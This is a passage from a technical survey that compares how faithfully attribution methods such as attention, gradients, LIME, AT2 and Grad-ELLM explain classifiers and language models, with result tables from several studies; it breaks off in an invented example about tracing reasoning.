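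They summarise each result in one score. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step *i*, *p*ᵢ the model's performance when the method chooses the tokens, and *b*ᵢ its performance when chance does. Let *b*_all be the performance with every token masked. Then:

*d*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ

*g*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *b*_all

score = Σᵢ ½(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ)(*d*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ₊₁) / Σᵢ ½(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ)(*g*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ₊₁)

The numerator is the area between the random curve and the method's curve. The denominator is the largest possible area, which a method would get if its first removal destroyed all the useful information. In an invented example with masking at 0%, 50% and 100%, random masking gives accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, and the method gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The areas are 0.10 and 0.25, so the score is 40%. A negative score means the method did worse than random.

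The experiment used RoBERTa and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with the same design that Jain and Wallace had studied. The bAbI datasets contain artificial stories, with questions that can be answered from one, two or three sentences of the story. Madsen and colleagues scored attention only for the LSTM, because there is no agreed way to turn a transformer's many attention weights into token scores. All the scores are percentages.

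| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient norm | LSTM: input × gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient norm | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
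| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

The best method depends on the task. For the LSTM on SNLI, attention scored 36.5 and integrated gradients −13.9. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, attention scored 15.7 and integrated gradients 37.8. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. In both models, integrated gradients had the highest mean on IMDB and SST and the lowest on every bAbI task.

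Faithfulness also depends on the model. Integrated gradients did worse than random for the LSTM on SNLI but was the best method for RoBERTa on the same data.

Attention had a higher mean than the gradient norm on all eight datasets, the same direction as in ICE. The intervals are clearly separated only on IMDB, SNLI and SST. This LSTM also has only one attention layer, directly before its output, so the result is weak evidence about attention in a transformer.

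The effect on SNLI is smaller than the scores suggest. The test masked only one of the two sentences, and the LSTM reached 67% from the other sentence alone, compared with 78% from both. If random masking lowered performance linearly from 78% to 67%, attention's score of 36.5 would mean an average lead over random masking of only 2 percentage points. On bAbI-1, where performance fell from 100% to 15%, a score of 66.5 would mean a lead of about 28 points under the same assumption.

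The rankings also depend on how many tokens the test masks at a time. Madsen and colleagues repeated the experiment masking one token per round, up to ten tokens. For the LSTM, integrated gradients was among the best methods on the bAbI tasks and the worst on IMDB, the reverse of the main results. They conclude that their findings still hold. That is true of the general finding that the best method varies with the task, but a developer would choose a different method for each of these tasks than the main results suggest.

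Masking tokens in smaller steps probably removes redundant words more effectively. With RoBERTa on bAbI-3, masking about 30 tokens at once by gradient ranking left accuracy at 65%. Masking 10 tokens one at a time, and retraining the model and recomputing the scores after each, lowered it to 30%.

### Leaked labels and replaced models

Masking can also reveal the correct label. Madsen and colleagues compute each attribution for that label, so the choice of masked words depends on it. Their example is the word "and", which might be slightly more common in positive reviews.

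Suppose "and" appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A model that uses only this word can classify 120 of the 200 reviews correctly, or 60%. Now suppose the attribution ranks "and" highly only in positive reviews, so the test masks it only there. Any review that still contains "and" must then be negative. A retrained model can label those 40 reviews negative and the other 160 positive, which gives 140 correct answers. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70% even though the test removed information.

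This problem, called label leakage, can make a method look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that it can't make a method look more faithful, so high scores are more trustworthy than low ones. Leakage may partly explain why integrated gradients scored −27.9 with RoBERTa on bAbI-3, since performance on that dataset rose at one point as the test masked more tokens. In the single-token version of the test, performance rose after integrated gradients had chosen only two tokens.

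The recursive version can reduce leakage, because a faithful method should rank "and" as important now that it indicates a negative review, so the next round would remove it. But this isn't guaranteed, and removing other words can create new leaks.

Retraining, like testing a fine-tuned copy, leaves the deployed model untested. Every point on the curve after the first comes from a newly trained model, so the score measures how well a method works for an architecture on a task. For example, a deployed classifier might rely on the name of the director Marlowe, although its training reviews also contain plenty of ordinary praise. After the test masks the name, a new model can learn from the praise and lose little accuracy, even though the deployed classifier still depends on the name.

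Hooker and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. That seems reasonable when the fall is large. But retraining also limits the test to models that are practical to train repeatedly, which excludes most large text generators.

### Planted words

Planting a cue avoids both problems, because the model under test stays the same and the researchers know what it should rely on. The protocol from Bastings and colleagues uses three kinds of shortcut:

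- **Single token:** one made-up token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- **Token in context:** the same tokens decide the label, but only if a particular third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

They copied examples from three datasets, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set each label to match the shortcut. Adding these examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on that token alone.

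They verified that the models had learned the shortcuts. Every model trained on data with shortcuts reached at least 99.7% accuracy on test examples that all contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those examples predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method put at the top of its ranking, averaged here over SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. A perfect method would score 1. Integrated gradients starts from a mask token for BERT and an unknown token for the LSTM.

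| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Input × gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. A score near 0.5 can mean that a method ranks one token high and the other low. On IMDB reviews with an ordered pair, a developer using the LSTM's gradient norms would have had to read down to about the 50th token in the ranking, on average, to find both tokens.

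Input × gradient showed the opposite pattern, performing well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Its perfect score on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts was misleading, because its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35 when the shortcut depended on a second token.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. For integrated gradients on IMDB, precision was 0.28 with a padding token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.99 with a mask token. Using 1,000 points instead of 100 made almost no difference, so comparing baselines is a better use of limited compute than adding points.

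Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether BERT has learned a simple word-level shortcut. Their experiments support this well, but the result may not extend to ordinary words. The planted tokens never occur in the original data, and the shortcut always determines the label. A word like "tender" is a weaker clue that appears in both positive and negative reviews and works together with many others. A method could therefore reliably find a single decisive cue but still rank many weak ones badly.

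The protocol also didn't test attention, so it can't settle whether attention or gradients are more faithful.

### Diagnostic comparisons from 2020 and 2025

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, returned to masking without retraining but compared more tasks and models than earlier work had. They used sentence pairs from e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweets, with three architectures. For each method, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, in order of importance, and calculated the area under the model's performance curve. A lower area is better because it means performance fell sooner.

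The table shows results for BERT, averaged over five trained copies. Input × gradient multiplies each entry of a token's embedding by its gradient, and the table includes two ways to combine these products into a score for the token.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input × gradient, mean of the products | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
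| Input × gradient, length of the list | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

The gradient norm easily beat random order on sentence pairs and tweets but not on film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, compared with fewer than 30 for the other two datasets. Length may explain the difference. However, with only 199 test reviews and results that varied by about 9 points between trained copies, a modest advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. RoBERTa's gradient norm did beat random masking on shorter film reviews in the retraining experiment.

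The results for input × gradient depended heavily on how the products were combined into a score for each token. Taking their mean ranks tokens in the same order as the standard formula, *e* · ∇*S*, and did about as well as random order on the short texts. Taking the length of the vector of products, which ignores their signs, did about as well as the gradient norm.

This agrees with two of the other tests, in which the gradient norm beat standard input × gradient for BERT on every planted shortcut and for RoBERTa on all eight retraining datasets. For fine-tuned transformer classifiers, the gradient norm therefore looks like the better default of the two. This may not hold for text generators, where ICE found that an unspecified gradient method was often no better than random.

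Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are best overall, but their overall score averages faithfulness with four other properties, such as agreement with human annotators. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME had the highest overall score (0.809), even though its faithfulness was much worse than the gradient norm's. A developer who needs faithful highlights should look at the faithfulness results separately.

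A follow-up involving two of the same researchers, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), did include attention, comparing it with integrated gradients and Shapley values on SNLI and FEVER. The models were BERT and BART, a transformer of similar age that can also generate text. The researchers took attention from the most important head in the last layer, whereas ICE averages over every head and layer.

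Masking the top tokens chosen by attention, Shapley values or integrated gradients changed the prediction more often than masking random tokens. Attention did best for BERT and Shapley values for BART, and both were generally stronger than integrated gradients. The best method therefore depended on the architecture, even on the same tasks. When only the top tokens were kept, no method was consistently ahead. Those results are also hard to interpret, because the paper's formula gives a point whenever the prediction stays the same, but its charts present lower scores as better.

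Sun and colleagues also measured how well each method's ranking matched the words that people had marked, as a percentage where higher means closer agreement:

| Model and dataset | Attention | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 77.6 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| BERT, FEVER | 56.9 | 61.1 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| BART, SNLI | 73.7 | 70.4 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
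| BART, FEVER | 52.2 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 60.9 |

Ten of the 12 results for agreement with people are below random. The same methods beat random at finding words whose removal changed the prediction, so agreement with people would have been a misleading test of faithfulness here.

The study appeared at a conference in April 2025. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprinted it in November 2026 without changing its scientific content, so the evidence is still limited to two small models and two tasks that involve comparing pieces of text.

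### Breast scans and the choice of replacement

Removing a feature from an image also requires choosing what to put in its place. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed image patches in order of importance, 5% at a time, and calculated the area under the model's confidence curve. A smaller area again means a more faithful method.

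The researchers compared four ways of removing patches from the scans. Two replaced them with black or white values outside the scans' normal range, and one used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the model from attending to them. All the methods in the table except random order combine gradients with attention weights or other internal values.

| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
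|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout ranks first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranks first with white patches or the darkest value, and the two tie under attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues stress that rankings depend on the replacement, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the change in order could be due to chance.

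The methods' margin over random order changes far more. With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of random, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. With attention masking, every method beat random by at least 0.095. An auditor who used only black patches might have concluded that none of these methods worked. The black patches probably disturbed the model so much that it hardly mattered which parts of the image they covered.

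This choice also affects how researchers design new methods. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce attribution maps that score well on tests of this kind. The tests need a reference image, such as a black, average-coloured or blurred one. A network trained with one reference image could learn to suit it, in which case its score with the same image would be weak evidence of faithfulness. Ju and colleagues found a similar effect in attribution methods, which did best when the perturbation operator resembled their own.

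The MRI study also compares attention and gradients more directly. Attention gives the same map for every class, while the gradient methods explain one class at a time. Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, where lower scores are better, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. Averaging raised gradient attention rollout from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with plain attention, and Grad-CAM from 0.336 to 0.475, clearly worse than plain attention.

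Much of the gradient methods' lead over attention therefore seems to come from using information about which class to explain. But averaging is a crude way to remove that information and may have damaged the maps in other ways. The figures also come from a single model, which classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly. GMAR's score under attention masking is 0.412 in one of the paper's tables and about 0.445 in another, so small gaps between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

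## Question answering and generated text

Most of the experiments so far asked a model for a single label. A chatbot that answers a question about a report writes many tokens, and an attribution method produces a separate set of scores for each one. Someone checking the source of a sentence in the answer needs one set of scores for the whole sentence, and would usually rather be pointed to a sentence or passage of the report than to individual tokens.

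### Scoring a whole answer

The probability of an answer *Y*, given a prompt *X*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *P*(*Y* | *X*) = Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *X*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Leave-one-out scores add up in the same way. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-probabilities of three answer tokens by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it lowers the log-probability of all three together by 0.8. Input × gradient scores also add up, but gradient norms don't, because the gradients for two answer tokens can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The norm for the whole answer can therefore be much smaller than the sum of the norms for its tokens.

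To score an input sentence, developers usually add up the scores of its tokens, which favours long sentences. If every token gets the same attention, a 40-token sentence scores four times as high as a 10-token one. Leave-one-out doesn't need this sum because it can delete the whole sentence at once. For a typical prompt built from BoolQ, with about 8 sentences and 146 words, this takes about 9 runs of the model, compared with 147 for deleting one word at a time.

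Each term in the formula depends on the earlier answer tokens as well as the prompt. Suppose a chatbot writes "The bridge opened in 1932. Traffic doubled after 1932." Deleting the sentence about the opening from the source document should make the first "1932" much less likely. The probability of the second may hardly change, because the model can copy the date from its own answer. The scores for the second sentence could therefore miss the passage the date originally came from. This problem is worse with models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

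### Similar attention, different deletion effects

Reading attention and gradients requires access to a model's internals, but many companies show customers at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. They compared four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They left out Claude and GPT-5 models, which provide no token probabilities.

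For a true-or-false question, they measured how strongly a model favours "true", then deleted one sentence *i* of the prompt at a time:

ℓ(*x*) = log *P*(true | *x*) − log *P*(false | *x*)

*effect*ᵢ = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without sentence *i*)

They did this on BoolQ and three other datasets. Like SNLI, ANLI pairs a passage with a statement, but people wrote its examples to be hard for models. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank, and RACE contains multiple-choice reading exams.

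The table gives the median *r*² over pairs of models, where *r*² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with another explains. The ANLI ranges cover its three rounds. The values for ANLI and RACE use a version of *r*² for more than two answers, so they can't be compared directly with those for BoolQ and WinoGrande.

| What is compared between two models | BoolQ | ANLI | WinoGrande | RACE |
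|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.443–0.531 | 0.224 | 0.791 |
| Deletion effects | 0.451 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.152 | 0.334 |
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 0.904 | 0.948–0.950 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.884–0.885 | 0.877 | 0.834 |
| Averaged attention in one, deletion effects in the other | 0.002 | 0.011–0.016 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

Different models attend to the same sentences, but those scores barely predict how deleting a sentence changes another model's answer. The attention figures come from only five open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

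Some of the agreement in attention may reflect the layout of the prompts. Each prompt has the same instructions, then a passage and a question, and models may divide their attention among these parts in similar ways whatever the passage says. Sentence length explains little of the agreement, since the *r*² for averaged attention on BoolQ stayed at 0.904 after Chlenski and colleagues controlled for length. The method of combining heads and layers matters much more. Rollout scores were almost unrelated to averaged attention, with an *r*² of at most 0.054, so the two methods can rank the same sentences very differently.

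The figure of 0.002 partly reflects a mismatch in signs. Attention is always positive, but a deletion effect is positive when a sentence supports "true" and negative when it supports "false". If the model attends strongly to decisive sentences of both kinds, the two relationships cancel out. Ignoring the sign of the effects raised the *r*² for averaged attention to 0.199, though part of that came from the question, which had both the most attention and the largest effects. Among sentences of the passage alone, *r*² was 0.136, or 0.114 after controlling for length. The *r*² for rollout was only 0.022.

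An *r*² of 0.136 means a correlation of about 0.37, so attention carries some information about which sentences matter. Chlenski and colleagues found that a different internal measure, how far deleting a passage sentence moved one model's final vector, did much better. That distance explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of the deletion's effect on another model's answer.

These comparisons use attention from one model and deletion effects from another, but they also limit how closely a single model's attention could match its own deletion effects, because the correlations among any three variables constrain one another. If two models' attention scores have an *r*² of 0.904, and the first model's attention has an *r*² of 0.002 with the second model's deletion effects, then the second model's own attention can't have an *r*² above about 0.12 with those effects. This limit applies to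 signed effects and is rough because it combines medians from different sets of pairs. Even so, averaged attention is unlikely to have been a good guide to signed effects within the same model.

Deletion in an open model is a more promising substitute for an auditor of a closed model. Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence in 82% of the prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer. In those prompts, the sentence that shared the most words with the question was GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. On the remaining prompts, the two models agreed only 47% of the time.

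The substitute worked less well for "false" answers. Even among the prompts with strong support, open and closed models agreed on the top sentence 53–68% of the time when Qwen answered "false", compared with 80–90% when it answered "true". A passage often states a true claim in one sentence, but a claim may be false because the passage never supports it, and deleting a sentence can't reveal missing support.

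Agreement between models was also lower for single words than for sentences. On BoolQ, the median *r*² for deletion effects was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. The drop was just as large among open models, whose results don't vary between runs, so measurement noise can't explain it. Conclusions about individual words are therefore less likely to carry over from one model to another than conclusions about sentences.

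### Learning a weight for each attention head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that some attention heads are much more informative than others. In one example, a model answers a question about the length of a kicker's field goals. One head attends to "27", "21" and "25", the distances in the answer, while two others attend to apparently unrelated parts of the passage.

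Their method, AT2, builds on ContextCite, an earlier method that estimates deletion effects separately for each answer:

1. Divide the document into sources, such as sentences.
2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Repeat this with 32 to 256 random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability, on the logit scale, from which sources were kept.

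A source's attribution score is its coefficient in the linear model. Because each run removes many sources at once, ContextCite can estimate the scores of 100 sentences with fewer than 100 runs. The fit also penalises non-zero coefficients, on the assumption that most answers rely on only a few sources. But ContextCite needs at least 32 new runs for every answer.

AT2 also learns from random removals, but it learns one coefficient per attention head and reuses those coefficients for every later answer. Write *a*ₗₕ(*s*) for the attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives to all the tokens of source *s*, averaged over the answer's tokens. Then:

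*score*(*s*) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ × *a*ₗₕ(*s*)

The coefficients θₗₕ can be negative. In an invented model with two heads, training has given head A a coefficient of 4 and head B a coefficient of −0.5:

| Sentence | Head A | Head B | Average attention | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 2.80 − 0.05 = 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

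Average attention ranks sentence 1 first because head B attends to it heavily. AT2 ranks it last because, in training, head B's attention didn't predict a drop in the answer's probability.

Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. The coefficients started out equal, which is the same as averaging attention, and were then adjusted to maximize the correlation between predicted and measured effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version on examples of the task being tested and another on a general collection of instructions.

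AT2 was tested on three models: Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about documents and summarised news, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. One measure was the fall in the answer's log-probability after the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The other was the rank correlation, across random subsets of the sources, between the summed scores of the sources kept and the answer's actual probability.

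AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient score that sums the absolute values of each gradient's entries. It matched ContextCite run with a substantial number of removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. The general version of AT2 performed about as well as the task-specific one, so a developer may not need training examples from the exact task. Coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

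Once trained, AT2 attributes an answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, while ContextCite needs at least 32 passes. AT2's 64,000 training runs take as much computation as using ContextCite with 32 passes on 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only for developers who expect to attribute more than 2,000 answers from the same model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages from a larger set. They kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asked each question again. The answers improved, and by more than when they chose passages with averaged attention or 32-run ContextCite. This is useful evidence from outside the deletion tests, but it doesn't prove that the scores reflected what the model had used the first time, because a method that simply found relevant passages could produce the same improvement.

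### Why both results can hold

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Chlenski and colleagues tested simple ways of combining attention (the average, the maximum and rollout). Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that averaging can fail badly. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a few informative ones would have little influence on an average. AT2's success shows that individual heads carry information about the effects of deletions, but extracting it required measuring thousands of them.

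The studies also measured effects on different outputs. AT2 predicts the probability of the answer the model gave, so a source that supports the answer has a positive effect whatever the answer is. On BoolQ, Chlenski and colleagues measured support for "true" even when the model answered "false". A fixed coefficient for each head couldn't produce the right sign for both kinds of answer, so AT2 would probably do badly on that measure too, unless someone first reversed the effects for "false" answers.

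Pooling sentences from different prompts doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When Chlenski and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average from the scores and effects, the *r*² for averaged attention on BoolQ rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

AT2 may also benefit from a test that resembles its training, which uses removals that block attention to a source. Attention weights are well suited to predicting the effect of such removals, and AT2 might do worse if the test replaced the source with other text. Another problem is that a model that gives "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities may attend to evidence for both, although it writes only one.

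### Soft perturbation and the amount of text kept

Tests that delete whole tokens treat every token in a rationale alike, whether its score was 0.9 or 0.4. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft perturbation, which damages each token in proportion to its score. If *x*ᵢ is a token's embedding and *a*ᵢ its attribution score, scaled to between 0 and 1, then:

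*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ ⊙ *e*ᵢ

The mask *e*ᵢ contains a random 0 or 1 for each entry of the embedding. In a sufficiency test, each mask entry is 1 with probability *a*ᵢ, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its embedding. A comprehensiveness test uses 1 − *a*ᵢ, so the same token keeps about 20%. The test no longer needs a fixed rationale length, and Zhao and Aletras argue that partly damaged embeddings are closer to normal input than text with missing words.

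One study measured how often each test rated a real attribution as more faithful than random scores, using five attribution methods on BERT-style classifiers. Soft perturbation raised the rate from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency. Even the best rate is close to that of a coin toss. The formulas treat any rise in probability as zero change, so some comparisons may have ended in ties, which count against the real attribution. Whether or not ties lowered the rates, a small lead on one of these tests is weak evidence for a method.

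Later researchers adapted the test to text generators by keeping or zeroing each token's whole embedding at random. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan, measures how much this version favours methods that keep more text. These are the uncorrected results for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDB. A higher sufficiency score is better. Value zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one token's internal representation at a time.

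| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every established method because they kept at least four times as much of the review. This flaw in the comparison probably also helped Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method.

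In their correction, the power α applied to each method's scores solves this equation, where *m* is the number of tokens and π is the average probability of keeping one:

(1/*m*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ^α = π

They repeat the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve. In the comprehensiveness test, π is instead the average probability of removal. Both tests compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one it chose, and divide the result by the change when all embeddings are set to zero.

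### Grad-ELLM and the corrected results

Grad-ELLM scores a token by how much its value vector contributes to the next token's logit, *S*, in each attention layer:

*H*ᵢ = max(0, λᵢ*v*ᵢ · ∂*S*/∂*output*)

Grad-ELLM computes λᵢ by rescaling the match between the query and each key to between 0 and 1. Softmax tends to give a few tokens nearly all the weight, while this rescaling lets others keep a moderate score. If λᵢ were the ordinary attention weight, the method would be attention × gradient with the negative scores set to zero. Grad-ELLM then adds up the scores from a chosen number of layers.

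The table shows the corrected results averaged over IMDB, SST-2, BoolQ and two text-generation datasets, one of questions about stories and one of biographies. Higher values are better throughout. DeepLIFT is related to input × gradient but compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.

| Method | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness |
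|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

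No method leads on both tests. Of these methods, Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but for sufficiency it beats only random scores.

Grad-ELLM's comprehensiveness lead is also fragile. On Mistral, it is 0.003 ahead of DeepLIFT. On Llama, the lead depends on BoolQ, where scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on all other datasets were below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on Llama is 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). Huang and Chan also chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each model and dataset using the same scores that the experiment then compared, but did not tune the other methods this way.

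Matching the amount of text makes the comparison with random scores fairer, but the results are still not encouraging. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores for sufficiency only when the test kept at least half of the text. For comprehensiveness, some methods beat them only when the test removed at least 60%. With Mistral, random scores had the best comprehensiveness on SST-2. This could mean that the methods rank the most important tokens badly, or that a model with most of its embeddings zeroed can't do the task, whichever tokens remain.

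Attention compared better with other methods on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It had the best average sufficiency, at 0.619 against 0.595 for input × gradient, and was a close second to Grad-ELLM for comprehensiveness, at 0.416 against 0.420. This suggests that rankings from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may not carry over to larger ones, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

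### Film reviews and factual questions

A simpler test in the same paper shows a clearer difference between tasks. It removes tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and records how often the model's prediction changes. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

| Model and method | IMDB | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
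| Llama, input × gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Llama, random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| Mistral, last-layer attention | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Mistral, input × gradient | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Mistral, random scores | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

Attention did better on both sets of film reviews, and input × gradient did better on BoolQ. This held for both models, and also when the test started from an empty input and restored the most important tokens first. On Llama, attention barely beat random scores on BoolQ.

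This fits Basu and Chakraborty's finding that attention usually beats gradients on sentiment tasks under deletion, and it adds a task, BoolQ, on which gradients beat attention. Length alone can't explain the reversal, because attention led on both short and long reviews. BoolQ requires the model to compare a question with a passage, but e-SNLI also requires a comparison, and attention usually led there. One dataset isn't enough to tell whether gradients are better for question answering in general.

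Scoring one IMDB review with Llama took 0.31 seconds for attention, 0.32 for Grad-ELLM, 0.63 for input × gradient, 6.5 for integrated gradients with 16 points, and 45 for value zeroing. A developer could therefore run both attention and input × gradient on a sample of questions and compare them in less time than integrated gradients would take.

### Tracing an answer through its reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the sentences it generates before the answer. The usual approach scores the influence of every preceding token on each output token, discards the scores of generated tokens, and adds up the rest. Walker and Ewetz (*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, 2025) argue that this loses the indirect influence.

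Their method, CAGE, keeps the scores of the generated tokens or sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. This gives a matrix *A* in which *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of generated sentence *i* that comes directly from earlier sentence *j*. The total influence adds up the routes of every length:

*total* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The calculation resembles attention rollout, but it follows influence from sentence to sentence instead of from layer to layer.

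In an invented example, a prompt contains "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "She gives away 5 pens". The model writes "She starts with 12 pens" and then "She has 7 left".

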